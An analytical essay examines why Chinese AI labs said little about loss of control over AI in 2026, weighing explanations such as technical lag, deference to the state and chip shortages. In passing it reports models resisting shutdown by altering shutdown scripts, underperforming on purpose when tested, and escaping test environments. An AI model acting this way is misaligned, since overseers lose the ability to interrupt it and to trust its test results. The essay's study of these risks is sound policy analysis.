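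Concern among scientists does not always lead to work on the problem. Zhou's laboratory produces some of the best Chinese research on dangerous abilities, but Huang's academy has not done much safety research, according to Logogram. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress the danger. Still, these men show that a Chinese expert can warn publicly about loss of control and keep a senior position, so the companies' relative silence needs an explanation other than the risk of losing such a position.

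Six explanations are plausible, and they can all be true at once. The events of 2026 favour two of them, the technical lag and deference to the state, and are the strongest evidence against a third, a shortage of computing power.

### Too far behind to see the danger

On 17 September 2026, Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers speed up until they too feel the risks. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he reasoned that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how capable their models are. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so it would benefit if Chinese developers sped up, although Xu also said it could not meet existing demand.

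People with less to gain than Xu accept his premise. Stan's *'Speed up their pace'* (2026) presents Xu's remarks alongside Qian's view that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at China's top labs think an existential threat is distant because their models trail the American ones by months or more. Chan's *China is scared of AI* adds that Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but think it is a long way from becoming dangerous because they are short of chips.

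If Chinese labs have voiced little concern mainly because their models lag behind, concern should grow as the models improve, starting with the strongest labs. That is roughly what happened. GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised Zhipu in August, and DeepSeek described its agents' misbehaviour in September. By early December both companies had mentioned loss of control in a document. Moonshot fits this pattern less well, because its Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment in August but the company gave Reuters no comment.

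The main difficulty with the lag as an explanation is that Americans worried long before they had any dangerous AI to look at. Chan recalls that Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans have always fitted new evidence into a story about AGI, whereas China's political leaders look at it without a conclusion in mind. The lag can explain why Chinese companies changed their tone in 2026, but not why OpenAI worried before it had a model.

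Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, gave Thompson a related explanation. He thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on American alignment and security work. That makes sense for published training methods, but every new model can fail in its own way, so a Chinese lab can't rely on Anthropic's tests of Claude to learn whether its own model deceives people.

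### Leaving the danger to the state

The Chinese state raised the risk of losing control of AI before most of the labs did. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the official language to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Xi Jinping also raised the risk in his Shanghai speech in July 2026.

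TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, produced the current text, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with research institutes and companies. Earlier versions described a future danger, but this one lists behaviour already reported in models. Some refused to shut down when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt a model and to trust its test results.

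The Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though the article did not call for slowing down.

Other official priorities compete with this one. TC260 names innovation as the first task. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that state security minister Chen Yixin's September essay on AI's threats does not mention human extinction. His greatest fear was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability. At the July conference, Graylin and colleagues heard that when regulators spoke of safety, they still mainly meant security and control of information.

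The same visitors found that the labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The launch requirements encourage this. To launch a chatbot, a company must submit a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. It must also show that the model correctly answers or refuses sensitive questions, which can mean testing it on 20,000 to 70,000 of them. An engineer who spends weeks on this may reasonably feel that he has dealt with safety, though none of this work would detect a model that resists being shut down.

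Companies follow binding rules even when doing so hurts their business. In 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America writes that some companies removed their agents from app stores after new rules on AI companions. If deference explains the companies' behaviour, most of them should start testing for loss of control at about the same time, once a binding rule requires it. CNA reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which will be a good test of this explanation.

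Deference does not explain everything. Official frameworks are advisory, which may be why the companies could overlook loss of control for two years after the 2024 text. But Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute before June 2026 that it checked internally used models for scheming, which no known rule required. DeepSeek published its policy 17 days after the *Qiushi* article, which looks like deference, but the four dangers it lists also closely follow the European code of practice. On balance, the evidence from 2026 makes deference a stronger explanation for the industry as a whole but a weaker one for Zhipu.

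### Suspicion of American motives

When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the Chinese reaction was hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called his proposal part of a "Cold War playbook". CNA reports that China Daily described the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering".

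Yet the official objection was to the slowdown and its sponsors, not to the idea that AI might escape control. Guo said the next day that countries must strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Global Times argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium similarly says that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

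Washington rejected the slowdown as well, so opposing it is a poor measure of concern in either country.

If politics were the main reason for the companies' silence about loss of control, they would have talked about it more freely before the quarrel and again once relations improved. They hardly mentioned it before the quarrel. Wu left it out of his 2025 roadmap, and the leaked transcript shows no sign that Liang Wenfeng raised it with his investors in May 2026. The evidence fits the second half of the prediction better. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on joint guardrails for AI, and two weeks later DeepSeek posted its policy, though only for a day. Politics probably made companies more careful for a few months, but it can't explain years of silence.

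### Too little computing power

Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai blamed American export controls, arguing that labs short of chips have fewer to use for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They said a government that really cared about safety would sell China more chips. Moonshot's technicians had also cited their shortage of chips when explaining why they did not study superintelligence.

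The argument is right that some tests take a lot of computing power. Checking whether a model would sabotage a long research project can mean running an agent for hours, many times over, and Chinese engineers also lose time adapting models to domestic chips. But the argument suits people who want the export controls lifted, and it implies that the labs with the most computing power will show the most concern. Alibaba, though, is at step 1, while the much smaller DeepSeek is at step 3. China Chatbot found the same deal-with-it-later attitude at every lab its writer visited, including those with plenty of computing power.

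A shortage of computing power may limit how thoroughly a lab tests, but much of what the labs have not done needs very little. Publishing a list of thresholds or naming the person who can stop a training run takes almost no computing power, and a founder needs none to say that he is worried. Even 1 per cent of the sandboxes that DeepSeek runs to train its agents would allow 30,000 safety trials a day. The events of 2026 weakened scarcity as an explanation more than they weakened any other.

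### What the founders wanted

Both labs at step 4, the top of the table, were started by people who feared AI, and no Chinese lab was. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Thompson that Western developers were also shaped by the science fiction they read when young. This influence may explain why they took the idea of superintelligence seriously before there was any evidence for it, which the lag does not explain.

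Founders' motives don't settle the matter, however, because companies can move far from where they began. DeepSeek moved from step 0 in May 2026 to step 3 in December under the same founder, and Zhipu moved almost as far. Motives change in the other direction too, as when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

The founding motive therefore better explains who was concerned early than who is concerned now. It may also affect how much a company gives up. None of the labs that started without a fear of AI is yet known to have given anything up over the risk of losing control. But few of them have had an incident as serious as the ones that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, so we can't tell whether they would.

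### Concern that stays private

Staff at Chinese labs may worry more than they say publicly. Zhipu says it has an unpublished strategy for existential risk, and DeepSeek reportedly kept its self-replication tests private.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle for people in China who worry about AI risk is money rather than ideology. Outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs, a graduate can't easily make a career of working on it. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but the law requires charities to work under the Communist Party's leadership, which makes it hard to fund independent organisations. An employee who left DeepSeek over safety could not count on a paid job at a campaign group, as an American might. No resignation in China like Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic is publicly known.

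But if many people were hiding this concern, it should come up when they think they are speaking privately. So far it mostly has not, either at Liang's closed meeting with investors or in the Moonshot technicians' talks with visitors.

A post by the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu, who feared Anthropic more than AI, shows what an employee can say in public. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates more of it. Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same thing if he refused. He also cut short a remark about communism because he feared the censors. By 18 September DeepSeek had not asked him to take the post down, and several prominent Chinese outlets had covered it sympathetically.

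Liu attacked American companies, so his freedom to write proves little about what would happen to an engineer who attacked his own. His post shows that at least one Chinese engineer felt trapped in a race he disliked, but not that he feared losing control of AI. The events of 2026 have neither confirmed nor ruled out private concern about loss of control.
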